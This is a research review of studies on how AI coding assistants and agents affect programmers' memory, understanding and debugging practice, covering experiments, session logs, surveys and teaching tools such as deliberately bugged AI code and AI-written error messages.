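Students were asked twice to recall any line of their own code. The results of this single question are too mixed to establish whether ChatGPT users forgot their code faster than the web search group. The share who could not recall a line rose from 24% to 41% among ChatGPT users and stayed at 4% in the search group. But the share who recalled a line accurately fell more in the search group, from 85% to 65%, than among ChatGPT users, from 48% to 45%.

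The ChatGPT users also spent about a third less time on the tasks, so they may have remembered less only because they spent less time with the code. Contractor and Reyes point out that when people choose how long to work, an experiment combines AI's effect on how long they work with its effect on how much they learn in that time. In their own essay experiment, where AI improved learning, both groups spent the same time on average. The distinction matters to a teacher who can set the length of a lesson, whereas an employer who adopts AI to save time is affected by both.

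The average for ChatGPT users also combines two ways of working. Fifteen students pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Comparing the two groups' recall would show whether students who write their own code lose much by passing errors to ChatGPT, but Bergh and colleagues had not planned this comparison and call for experiments that assign students to each way of working.

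### Children who learned Python with Codex

An early experiment with a longer delay found no loss. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. The children worked through up to 45 tasks over seven sessions. 33 of the children could type a description and have Codex insert the code, while the other 36 wrote everything themselves. Codex was then a code-generating model, and OpenAI later gave its agent the same name.

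The editor flagged errors as the children typed, Python reported errors when they ran the code, and instructors rejected wrong solutions with a written comment. Children with Codex encountered 1.28 errors per program they wrote, compared with 2.17 for the others, mainly because the Codex group made fewer syntax errors.

All the children took unaided tests a day after the training and again a week later. They had to write and modify new programs, so the tests measured skill.

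| | Codex | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs during training | 80% | 44% |
| Writing new programs after a day | 61% | 63% |
| Writing new programs after a week | 59% | 50% |
| Modifying programs after a week | 48% | 35% |

Children who had encountered about 40% fewer errors did no worse on the later tests, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that children don't need to encounter every error to learn, but the groups were small. For writing new programs after a week, the data are compatible with anything from about 7 points of harm to 25 points of benefit.

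One result fits the idea that errors provide useful practice. In the test a week later, children who had used Codex encountered more errors per program than children who had not (1.58 against 0.99, p = 0.042). Kazemitabaar and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Children who had not used Codex skipped 33% of the tasks, compared with 14% for the Codex group, and a child who skips a task makes fewer errors. The two groups also had similar error rates in the test after one day, when any lack of practice should already have shown.

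The lessons required the children to do more than a developer has to do when using an agent. After each program, they had to modify a working solution without Codex. They submitted Codex's code unchanged in 49% of the tasks where they used it, but they then had to understand it well enough to change it. The researchers acknowledge that this exercise may itself have taught the concepts.

Codex seemed to help mainly the children who already knew more. Among children who had scored higher on a test of Scratch, a block-based programming language, those who used Codex scored 86% on writing new programs a week later, and those who didn't scored 63%. Among children with lower Scratch scores, the figures were 34% and 36%. Cognitive load theory predicts that ready-made solutions will help the least experienced most, but these children were all new to Python, and each subgroup had only 16 to 18 children.

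### Conflicting results and different tests

Other studies have found that AI improves performance without a matching change in learning or understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants worked on existing software using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor. With it, they finished sooner and passed more tests, but their understanding of the code did not detectably improve. The experiment had only 15 participants. Those who understood the code better had gone back to inspect and revise it more often, though the experiment did not assign anyone to do this.

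Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Alakmeh and colleagues (2026), in which 21 participants showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Those who relied on AI to steer their work did well only while they had it. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* covers an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026). Their paper's title summarizes the result as "Less stress, better scores, same learning". A meta-analysis that Bergh and colleagues cite found faster work and better scores with AI in programming education, but no significant advantage in learning.

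*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared developers working with a human partner and developers working with Copilot, and found knowledge transfer in both settings. This mildly positive result shows that developers can learn from an AI assistant, but the study had no group working alone. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of a teaching tool, had no group without AI.

The table puts the four experiments with the most detailed results next to Shen and Tamkin's.

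| Experiment and sample | AI tool and comparison | Feedback during the work | What the test measured | Delay | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, 52 programmers | Chat assistant, no AI | Python's errors and warnings | Knowledge of a new library | None | Lower scores |
| Balepur and colleagues, 54 students | Agent, restricted chatbot | Preview of the game | Memory and understanding of their own program | None | Lower quiz scores, similar ability to extend the program |
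| Oertel and colleagues, 35 students, academics and professionals | Chat assistant, no AI | Test suite and details of failed tests | Ability to find faults in their own program | Same session | Slower, fewer faults found |
| Bergh and colleagues, 55 students | ChatGPT, web search | Autograder scored the code | Memory of the tasks, some general concepts | None and 48 hours | Lower recall both times |
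| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 69 children | Code generator, no AI | Python's errors and instructors' comments | Skill with new programs | One day and one week | No significant difference |

The experiments may conflict largely because they tested different things. The clearest losses are in memory and understanding of code that people have just produced with AI. The only experiment in the table that asked people to write new programs without help found no loss. Both results can hold because a person can fail to recognise their own code and still be able to write a similar program. But Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered knowledge that people could use in later programs and still found a loss, so the difference between tests cannot explain the whole conflict.

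Engagement may explain some of the remaining difference. The children had to modify every program, while Shen and Tamkin's participants could finish a task without understanding the code. Age, experience and the difficulty of the material also differed, so the cause cannot be determined by comparing the experiments.

No experiment in the table randomly varied how much verifier feedback people saw. AI users had little to debug in Balepur and colleagues' experiment but often had to respond to failed tests in Oertel and colleagues'. The loss was smaller in the second experiment, as we would expect if errors help people understand a program. But the first experiment used an agent and the second a chat assistant, and one asked about names and purposes while the other asked people to find faults.

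The delays are also short for judging how professional skill develops. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of personalised AI tools in computer science education, which found that most studies lasted a single semester and provided too little evidence about long-term retention and transfer. Developers who use an agent for one afternoon still have whatever they learned in earlier years without one, so an experiment of that length cannot show what happens to someone who never had those years.

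## Copilot and agent users observed and interviewed

In the experiments, researchers chose the task, the tool and the time limit. At work, developers have more choice, including whether to read an error message, paste it into a chat or let an agent handle it without their seeing it. Chat logs, screen recordings and project histories show how often developers do each of these, but seldom what they learned, because few of the researchers tested them afterwards.

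### From checking suggestions to supervising agents

The first version of GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, completed code as a programmer typed but could not run it. The programmer judged each suggestion, ran the program and dealt with any errors. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) summarises several studies of this way of working. Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) found that most of their 24 participants preferred having Copilot because it gave them a useful starting point, although they struggled to understand, edit and debug its code. Barke and colleagues (2023) watched 20 programmers and found that they used Copilot to work faster when they knew what to do next and to explore options when they were unsure. Mozannar and colleagues (2024) found that checking suggestions took 22.4% of programmers' time.

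Prather and colleagues reported in 2024 that tools such as Copilot could hide a struggling student's difficulties or add to them.

Coding agents have since taken over much of the work of running and checking code, and many developers now use them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

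People also seem to start a smaller share of their sessions to fix something broken. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, which a language model sorted by main purpose. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Some of this fall came from growth in writing and data analysis, which went from about 10% to 20% of sessions. But if all other kinds of work had kept the same proportions to one another, that growth would have lowered the share only to about 29%.

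The rest of the fall may have happened because agents fix errors as they work, so nobody needs to open a new session to fix them. If an agent builds a feature and repairs twenty failing tests along the way, the session counts as building. This part of the fall therefore doesn't mean that programs failed less often.

### Errors that developers hand to the AI

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a detailed record of developers passing errors on to the AI. They collected 11,579 chat sessions that 899 developers had saved in public code repositories between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers used Copilot or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A language model labelled each of the 74,998 messages with one or more purposes.

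| What the developer did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Reported any kind of failure | 24.0% |
| Described a symptom in words | 14.8% |
| Pasted an error log | 8.8% |
| Reported that an earlier fix had not worked | 3.8% |
| Asked about the project or its existing code | 8.2% |
| Asked the AI to check code or results | 4.0% |

Developers who reported a failure rarely said what in the code had caused it. They pasted compiler errors or wrote messages such as "Nope, still gray", and left the diagnosis to the AI. When they asked about the project, they usually asked how it behaved and seldom what a particular piece of code did.

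Many of the symptoms developers described did not come from a machine verifier. One developer complained that a "table doesn't update until I refresh". Unless someone has written a test for that, every check will pass. The developer noticed the fault by using the program and knowing what it should do. People who work this way get much less practice at finding causes, but they still practise detecting faults, which Schooler and Anderson's students learned poorly when a tutor did it for them.

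When developers paste logs, the division of labour is reversed, with Python or the compiler detecting the fault and the AI diagnosing it. After first pasting a log, developers pasted another in their next message about a quarter of the time, and one did so 13 times in a row. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment described a similar cycle, in which each AI fix led to a new error and they understood no more than before.

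Debugging also took up most of some sessions. Tang and colleagues found that in about a fifth of the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages, more than half the messages reported failures. These sessions typically began with a request to change something, and the share of messages reporting a failure rose from 44% to 60% as the sessions went on.

A chat log contains only what the developer typed. Some of these developers may have worked out the cause before pasting the error, or read the AI's explanation closely afterwards. Most of the repositories were also small personal projects, where a developer may care less about understanding the code than someone who maintains a bank's payment system.

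Tang and colleagues left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents such as Claude Code, which do more work between messages. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with such agents, mostly Claude Code, from developers who agreed to publish them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer finally saved to the project.

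In the Claude Code sessions, these developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. An objection could be a correction, a rejection or a failure report. They objected about as often when the agent was writing all the code, so people who have stopped writing code evidently still judge the result. The figures do not show whether they did so by reading an error, reading the code or noticing a visible fault, such as a button of the wrong colour.

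Debugging was the main purpose of only 12% of prompts in this dataset. This figure isn't comparable with Tang and colleagues' 24%, because the two teams labelled messages differently. The 12% also excludes every error that an agent fixed before returning control to the developer, which are the errors a developer is least likely to learn from.

Some faults got past both the agent and the developer. Baumann and colleagues scanned the saved changes with Semgrep, a program that looks for known security weaknesses. They found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 added lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The sessions may have involved different kinds of software, so the agents may not account for the whole gap. But an automated checker could have reported each weakness during the session.

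Knowing the subject still helps when an agent runs into trouble. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, a model rated how well each person seemed to understand the task. When sessions involved errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, those rated as experts reached a verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5% to 7%.

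These comparisons account for the type and estimated value of the task. However, the model judged expertise partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a user could look like a novice because the session was going badly. Expertise also meant knowledge of the task, which could be accountancy rather than programming. The figures support the view that oversight needs knowledge, but they don't show that people gain this knowledge by supervising agents.

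### What developers watch and read

Logs cannot show whether a developer looked at the screen. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) from projects the developers had already contributed to.

The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. When the agent changed code, they then examined the diff, a display of the changed lines, 67% of the time, but read the agent's explanation of the change only 31% of the time. They also tested or debugged by hand on 21 of the 33 issues.

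These figures probably overstate the attention that agents get in everyday use. Participants were thinking aloud while a researcher watched, and most had never used such an agent. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than today's models, so participants had good reason to check its work. Excluding four issues that developers dropped for unrelated reasons, they were satisfied with the final code for 16 of the remaining 29.

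When an agent ran a project's tests and they took a long time, one participant realised that they must be failing and began working on the problem by hand while the agent was still waiting for the result. Experience with the project let the developer infer this from the delay alone, which a newcomer could not have done.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested what developers understood after working with Copilot, which by then could work as an agent. Ten experienced web developers spent up to two and a quarter hours using it to add features to an unfamiliar application. They could run the researchers' 136 tests at any time but not see the test code. After each task, they explained their process and how their solution worked. Qiao and colleagues scored the explanations for the first two tasks out of 14 and divided the developers into four groups.

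| Developers | Tests passed | Explanation score | Prompts asking the agent to check its work | Time spent watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 104.5 on average | 10.8 | About 17% | 24.7% |
| One | 112 | 0 | 29.5% | 11.7% |
| One | 31 | 10 | 6.5% | 38.0% |
| Four | 43.5 on average | 8.5 | 20.0% | 11.3% |

The developer in the second row passed more tests than the average for the most successful group but could explain nothing, saying "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." They often pasted in runtime errors and asked the agent to investigate. The developer in the third row passed few tests but explained the work well. Performance and understanding usually went together, with eight of the ten developers above the middle on both measures or below it on both, but passing tests would not have revealed the second-row developer's lack of understanding.

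The five developers with the better explanations spent about 27% of their time watching the agent, compared with 11% for the other five, and did more of their own testing on the command line. The four in the first row spent only 1.5% of their time looking at the source code. They may have understood the work by following the agent's steps and trying out the application. That would fit the later experiments on vicarious failure, in which students learned well by observing someone else's attempts.

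This is only a possibility, because there were only ten people. Developers who understood the application better may have found the agent's work easier to follow, and so watched more of it. The explanations also covered only code the developers had just produced.

Watching agents work is also becoming less practical as they run for longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they worked. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting, when they left it alone. Some supervised other agents while they waited, and one mentioned watching YouTube. When they found a fault in review, many handed it back to the agent. One said, "I just tell it there's a bug, and it usually fixes it."

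### Approving steps in advance

When an agent asks permission for each step, the developer has a reason to look at what it is about to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users approved all actions in advance in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the person.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is hard to do without following the work.

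That interpretation is reasonable for the turns that people interrupted, but it explains little about the other 91%, when they may have been watching closely or doing something else. The comparison also mixes the effect of experience with differences between people. It covers only users who had joined within the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the beginning.

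Anthropic also studied its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes it unlikely that people were simply neglecting the agent. But each intervention was a chance for a person to notice a problem and think about it, and by December each session had fewer of them on average. The data do not show whether Anthropic's engineers understood their code any less as a result.

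### Meta's agent for failing tests

In all these studies, a developer at least started the agent. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that a failing test can start. It repairs faults in code already in the company's shared repository.

When a test fails there, a rule-based program collects the error message and searches recent changes for the one that caused the failure. It then creates a task for the engineer responsible and passes the details to the agent. The agent reads files, edits the code and reruns the tests, using the results to revise its repair. Once the checks pass, a second language model assesses whether the repair passes the test in an inappropriate way. The agent sends its repair for review only after this assessment, either to the engineer whose change broke the test or to the test's author.

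That engineer can therefore receive a failure and a finished repair at almost the same time. In a trial on 123 past failures, the agent went through an average of 11.8 rounds of feedback. Someone repairing the fault by hand would have had to interpret those results, but the reviewer can skip them. Feedback from tests and code analysis raised the share of failures the agent solved from 28.5% to 42.3%.

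Reviewers at Meta received a record of the agent's steps and evidence that the checks had passed, and they could accept, change or reject each repair. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the agent's repairs and added 25.5% of all its repairs to the repository. More than half of the repairs were therefore reviewed but never added. Some may have been unnecessary by the time engineers reviewed them, but there is no sign in these figures that engineers approved whatever passed the tests.

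Engineers expressed gratitude and surprise in their comments. Some found a partly correct repair a useful starting point, and some repairs led to discussions of deeper problems in the code. These engineers may have learned at least as much as they would have by making the repairs by hand. Engineers also complained that it was often hard to find an expert to review the agent's changes. An organisation that automates repairs still needs someone who understands the faults, and Maddila and colleagues did not measure whether engineers gain that understanding by reviewing repairs.

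### More tests and faster reviews

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for signs in developers' projects that agents had made them careless. The study started from the theory of automation complacency, which holds that people watch a reliable machine less carefully. It used 11 measures of coding, testing and reviewing to follow 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers from repositories without agent activity.

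The comparison used a method called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame agents for anything that changed at the same time. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with agents:

effect = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

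| Measure | With agents | Without agents | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per review | 5.0 to 3.5 (−1.5) | 4.8 to 3.4 (−1.4) | −0.1 |
| Changes that include tests | 30% to 38% (+8 points) | 31% to 33% (+2 points) | +6 points |

In this example, reviewers wrote far fewer comments in the repositories with agents, but comments fell by about as much in the other repositories, so almost none of the drop is attributed to agents. Most of the increase in testing is attributed to them.

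Awan's actual results were similar. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in the control repositories. Coding effort stayed about the same, and all three measures of testing improved slightly in the group with agents. The largest effect was a 76.8% increase in the length of descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added to the project.

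This is the best evidence against the idea that developers put in less effort once they have agents. The control group matters especially for reviewing, because without it the decline in reviewing would have looked like an effect of agents.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally if no agents had arrived. That could be wrong if, for example, the projects that adopted agents were already growing faster or introducing stricter rules on testing. The control group may also include AI users, since developers in a repository without visible agent activity may still use ChatGPT or an agent that leaves no trace. If AI has made people review more hastily everywhere, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that effect. The result is therefore evidence against agents in a particular repository being the cause, but not against AI in general being the cause.

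Other findings on code review depend heavily on how researchers count. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined GitHub pull requests and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written ones had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Developers seem to have become more careful with agents' code, at least in these projects.

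But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared with a comparable figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found the opposite trend, in which they approved more and commented less over time.

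Even perfect counts of tests and reviews would not show whether developers had become more skilled. A developer who tested only half their changes before adopting an agent might test all of them afterwards. They may have learned to think about how code fails, or the agent may write the tests, run them and repair the code while the developer reads "all tests pass". The project history can look the same either way. Longer descriptions are equally ambiguous, since agents write those too.

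More tests also mean more verifier feedback. If the agent receives that feedback rather than the developer, Awan's finding is a good sign for the software but leaves open whether the developer is learning.

### What developers report about their own learning

Interviews and surveys at least let researchers ask about learning directly. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) analysed interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil who had between four months and about two years of experience. Their decision to use AI for a task depended more on whether they could check the answer than on the task's deadline or difficulty. One participant had a stricter rule: "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

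That rule protects developers well because they can recognise a bad repair and still do unfamiliar work themselves, where an error is most likely to teach them something. Participants mentioned other precautions, including reviewing code before accepting it, asking the AI for explanations and continuing to practise without it.

The people who most need the rule have the most trouble applying it. A beginner who has never seen a coroutine may not realise that they can't judge a program that uses one. Bastos and Ribeiro call a related problem the formative paradox. According to their participants, employers increasingly want critical judgement, but AI encourages shallow learning that makes it harder to develop. Participants also felt more capable with AI but felt that the result was less their own.

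For experienced developers, the evidence of changed habits is better than the evidence of fading skills. Mali and colleagues surveyed 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, who rated how well each of 26 statements described their work with AI and without it. With AI, they reported using a debugger less, searching documentation less, breaking problems down less and talking less with colleagues about technical problems. They also reported less deep focus and less control over the code. Ratings for writing and fixing code differed little.

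Respondents with at least five years' experience reported larger changes. The survey asked about activities and experiences and did not test anyone, so this does not show that they had lost more skill. Experienced respondents also had more to compare with. Of the 14 respondents with less than five years' experience, 12 had programmed without AI for no more than two years, so some may barely have known that way of working.

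Using a debugger less is not necessarily a loss, either. Mali and colleagues cite research from before the spread of AI that found developers used debuggers less than expected. Someone who used to step through a program line by line may now find the cause of a bug by reading an agent's explanation, or may have stopped looking for causes.

Self-reports of learning are weak evidence because people often misjudge how much they have learned. Students in Corbett and Anderson's study did, though AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study were right that they had learned less. Without a test, a reader cannot tell whether a self-report is accurate.

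The setting can also distort the answers. Bastos and Ribeiro found that participants tended to deny that they themselves depended on AI, as people might when talking to a researcher about their job. Most of their participants came through a personal network, while Mali and colleagues relied on volunteers from a university and online forums. Mali and colleagues' survey also put the ratings for work with and without AI side by side, which may have encouraged people to report a contrast.

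Reports of what people do are easier to check than reports of what they learned. Developers' reports of using debuggers less agree with Tang and colleagues' logs, in which developers described symptoms and left the diagnosis to the AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 agent users, found that most thought agents reduced their workload but many found supervising them mentally demanding. That mental demand fits the frequent objections in Baumann and colleagues' data and suggests that developers have not stopped thinking. Logs do not measure learning, so support for the claim that AI makes learning shallower comes from some of the experiments.

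Some developers make a deliberate effort to keep up with the code their agents write. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussions on Reddit, in which one developer described reading the code after each run to maintain a "mental model of how the code works". Others continued to write the most difficult parts themselves. People who post at length about supervising agents are probably more reflective than most, so these accounts don't show what is usual.

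Park and colleagues based their description of this work on an older one by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines such as autopilots. Sheridan's last stage is "Learn", in which the supervisor thinks about what happened in order to plan better next time. For coding agents, they changed this to "Update Assets", an optional stage in which developers record lessons in files that the agent will read.

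A developer who notices that an agent keeps putting `time.sleep` into Trio programs might add a rule against it to such a file. That developer has learned something, and the agent should make the mistake less often. But someone who joins the project later may never see a program freeze, and will learn why the rule exists only if the file explains it and they read the explanation.

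## Exercises and tools that return failures to the learner

When an agent repairs its own errors, a developer who wants to learn from them has to search a log. Some teachers and toolmakers have tried to get people to look at faults again. They plant bugs in working code, rewrite error messages, point students to the faulty line, or make people explain AI-written code before they can use it. These methods often change how people work, but few researchers have tested whether people become better at finding faults on their own.

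### Bugs planted in correct AI code

Current models usually solve beginners' exercises at the first attempt, which gives students little reason to read the code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* describes an attempt to give them a reason by having the AI make deliberate mistakes. Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues tried this in 2025 in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Of the 1,037 enrolled students, 917 attempted at least one of five tasks, such as finding the last zero in a list or adding two binary numbers. Students had a week and needed to solve two tasks for credit. The instructions warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully.

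The platform worked like this:

1. The student describes the program in words, and GPT-4o mini writes it in C.
2. The platform runs the code on hidden tests before the student sees it.
3. If a test fails, the student gets the code unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug. It often arises because the student's description was wrong or incomplete.
4. If every test passes, the platform tells the same model to write five versions of the program, each with a realistic bug.
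5. The platform compiles and tests these versions, and the student gets the first one that runs but fails a test. If there isn't one, the student gets the correct program, which happened about 7% of the time.
6. The student sees the failed test and can edit the code or send another prompt. If the new prompt produces correct code, the platform plants another bug.

Students could therefore rarely finish a task by prompting alone, and nothing on the screen told them whether a bug was natural or planted.

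One task was to sort part of an array (a numbered list of values) into ascending order. The planted bug below changes where the inner loop starts. The changed line comes from the researchers' examples, and the other lines complete the program in a standard way.

```c
for (int i = start; i <= end; i++)
    for (int j = start; j <= end; j++)    // correct: int j = i + 1
        if (array[i] > array[j])
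            swap(array, i, j);
```

The correct program compares each position only with later ones, so it never disturbs the positions it has already filled. With the bug, the inner loop goes back to the beginning every time and undoes earlier work. This is what happens to the list 3, 1, 2:

| Outer loop has finished with | Correct program | Program with the planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
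| Second position | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Third position | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The faulty program compiles and runs, but a test that expects 1, 2, 3 receives 3, 2, 1. A student who sees the numbers in descending order will probably suspect the comparison, and changing `>` to `<` makes this program sort correctly. The tests would then pass even though the student never found the line that the platform changed. A student who traced the values by hand, as in the table, would learn why the inner loop has to start at `i + 1`.

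The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each consisting of one student's work on one task. The table shows how students responded when the AI's first reply in a session contained a bug.

| | Natural bug | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Sent another prompt first | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Succeeded after editing | 63.3% | 92.2% |
| Succeeded after prompting | 43.3% | 87.7% |
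| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

Planted bugs may not have been easier to find. The platform planted one only when the student's prompt had produced a correct program, so students usually had only a small repair to make. A natural bug could mean that the student had misunderstood the task and might have to rewrite much of the program. Students whose first prompt worked may also have been stronger programmers. The mix of bugs also varied by task. On the binary addition task, 93% of first replies contained a natural bug and under 4% a planted one, while on the easiest task about half contained a planted one. The shift from prompting to editing was clear on the two easiest tasks but not statistically significant on the sorting and matrix tasks.

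The researchers counted a new prompt as successful if the AI's next program would have passed without the new bug the platform planted in it. The 87.7% success rate for prompting therefore shows that most students could still describe the task properly, but not whether they had found the fault. Some kept prompting anyway. Across all planted bugs, including later ones in a session, students edited first 49% of the time and prompted first 48% of the time.

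In 2024, more than 900 students on the same course used a version of the platform that did not let them edit code. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a prompt failed, these students focused more on clarifying what they wanted than on tracing the code or examining the tests. The 2025 students could edit the code and were given code worth editing, which probably explains some of the difference, though the two years also differed in other ways.

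After the 2025 exercise, about 52% of students agreed the bugs were easy to locate and fix, and 64% agreed they understood their own code better than the AI's. Some valued seeing mistakes they would not have made themselves. The warning about mistakes resembles the encouragement used in error management training.

But the exercise had no comparison group and no debugging test before or afterwards. Like the autograder penalties in British Columbia, it changed students' behavior, but nobody knows whether it affected their later abilities.

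### Error messages explained by language models

Before AI, teachers disagreed about whether clearer compiler messages helped. Language models made such messages easy to produce for any program, but the first results were disappointing. In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) asked 106 first-year students to repair six short C programs. For each program, the student was randomly shown the compiler's own message, an explanation by GPT-4 or one that Santos had written by hand in the style of the Rust compiler.

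GPT-4's explanations were accurate, and every one included a corrected copy of the whole program. But students with GPT-4's help were faster than students with the compiler's message on only one of the six programs, which used a reserved word as a variable name. On another, which had a function with a missing parameter, they were about 15 seconds slower. Students with handwritten explanations were faster than both other groups on four programs. When the error was a missing opening brace, the median student with a handwritten explanation finished about two minutes sooner than the median student with the compiler's message.

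Nearly all the students fixed nearly all the programs, so the experiment could mainly detect differences in speed. GPT-4's longer answers may have taken more time to read than they saved. Students still preferred them to the compiler's messages.

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) found the same gap between preference and performance in a more recent experiment. In it, 103 people each had three attempts to repair a faulty Python program. Participants saw Python's own error message, a short AI-written one that suggested what to do, or a longer AI-written one that also explained the likely cause.

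| Share who repaired the program | Python's message | Short AI message | Longer AI message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 less proficient participants | 46% | 54% | 42% |
| 65 more proficient participants | 68% | 82% | 90% |

People rated the AI messages better, especially the short ones, but the differences in repair were not statistically significant. Only 12 or 13 of the less proficient people saw each message, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The AI messages came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might write better ones.

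Averages may also hide where an explanation is most useful. For one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the AI messages identified the right one. Three of the 9 people who saw Python's message repaired that program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw an AI message. These groups are very small, but the result is consistent with Barik and colleagues' finding that people did well when a message pointed to the real cause.

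Moraru and colleagues cite a larger randomised study in which messages written by a GPT model reduced repeated runs and extra attempts. This is encouraging evidence that the messages improve performance, but it doesn't show whether they improve learning.

### Tools that help students locate a fault

Finding a logical fault is often harder than reading an error message, because the program runs and no message names the faulty line. *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance* (Artser, Karol and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for this situation by JetBrains, which makes programming editors. When a student's program fails a test, the assistant obtains a corrected version from earlier submissions or from GPT-4o. It hides this version from the student and compares it with the student's code to choose breakpoints, which are lines where the program pauses so the student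 can inspect its values. A hint at each breakpoint explains what to look for.

In a 90-minute classroom pilot, only 8 of 20 students used the assistant. Artser and colleagues think this was most likely because the students knew too little Kotlin, the language of the exercises, and syntax errors held them up. On average, the eight users rated the breakpoints 3.13 out of 5 for correctness and the explanations 3.25 for clarity. Some students also wanted the tool to show the corrected program, which would have let them pass the error to the tool instead of fixing it by hand with guidance.

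CodeHinter, a similar tool for Python, also begins with a failing test. It can highlight up to three suspicious lines, suggest variables to print, or offer three possible fixes, only one of which is right. *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten undergraduates, who found the tool useful and liked the line highlighting most.

That preference creates a problem for learning. Kurniawan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that beginners struggle to find bugs but can usually fix them once found. A tool that highlights the faulty line makes the repair easier by doing the step that students most need to practise. It may still be a good compromise for a beginner who would otherwise give up, particularly if the highlighting becomes less specific as the student improves. The pilot could not show this because it tested usability and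 did not measure later debugging without the tool.

### Predicting or explaining code before using it

Another approach tries to make people understand AI-written code when they accept it. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) built seven versions of it in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. In lead-and-reveal, the student says what the program's next step should be before the AI shows the line for it. In trace-and-predict, the student steps through the finished code and predicts the values of its variables. A third technique plants three or four errors for the student to fix.

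In the first experiment, 82 students in a data structures course used one of the seven techniques or an ordinary AI assistant, then wrote two similar programs without help. In the second, 42 students used improved versions of the two most promising techniques and the ordinary assistant, then filled in missing lines without help.

| | Ordinary assistant | Lead-and-reveal | Trace-and-predict |
|---|---|---|---|
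| Average unaided score, first experiment | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Average unaided score, second experiment | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time with the AI, second experiment | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |

The gains in the first experiment look large, but each group had only 10 or 11 students and none of the gains was statistically significant. In the second experiment, lead-and-reveal came last. Its one advantage was that students' confidence matched their scores slightly better than with the other methods, though the match was still weak. Lead-and-reveal may help, but these results do not establish that, and it did take extra time.

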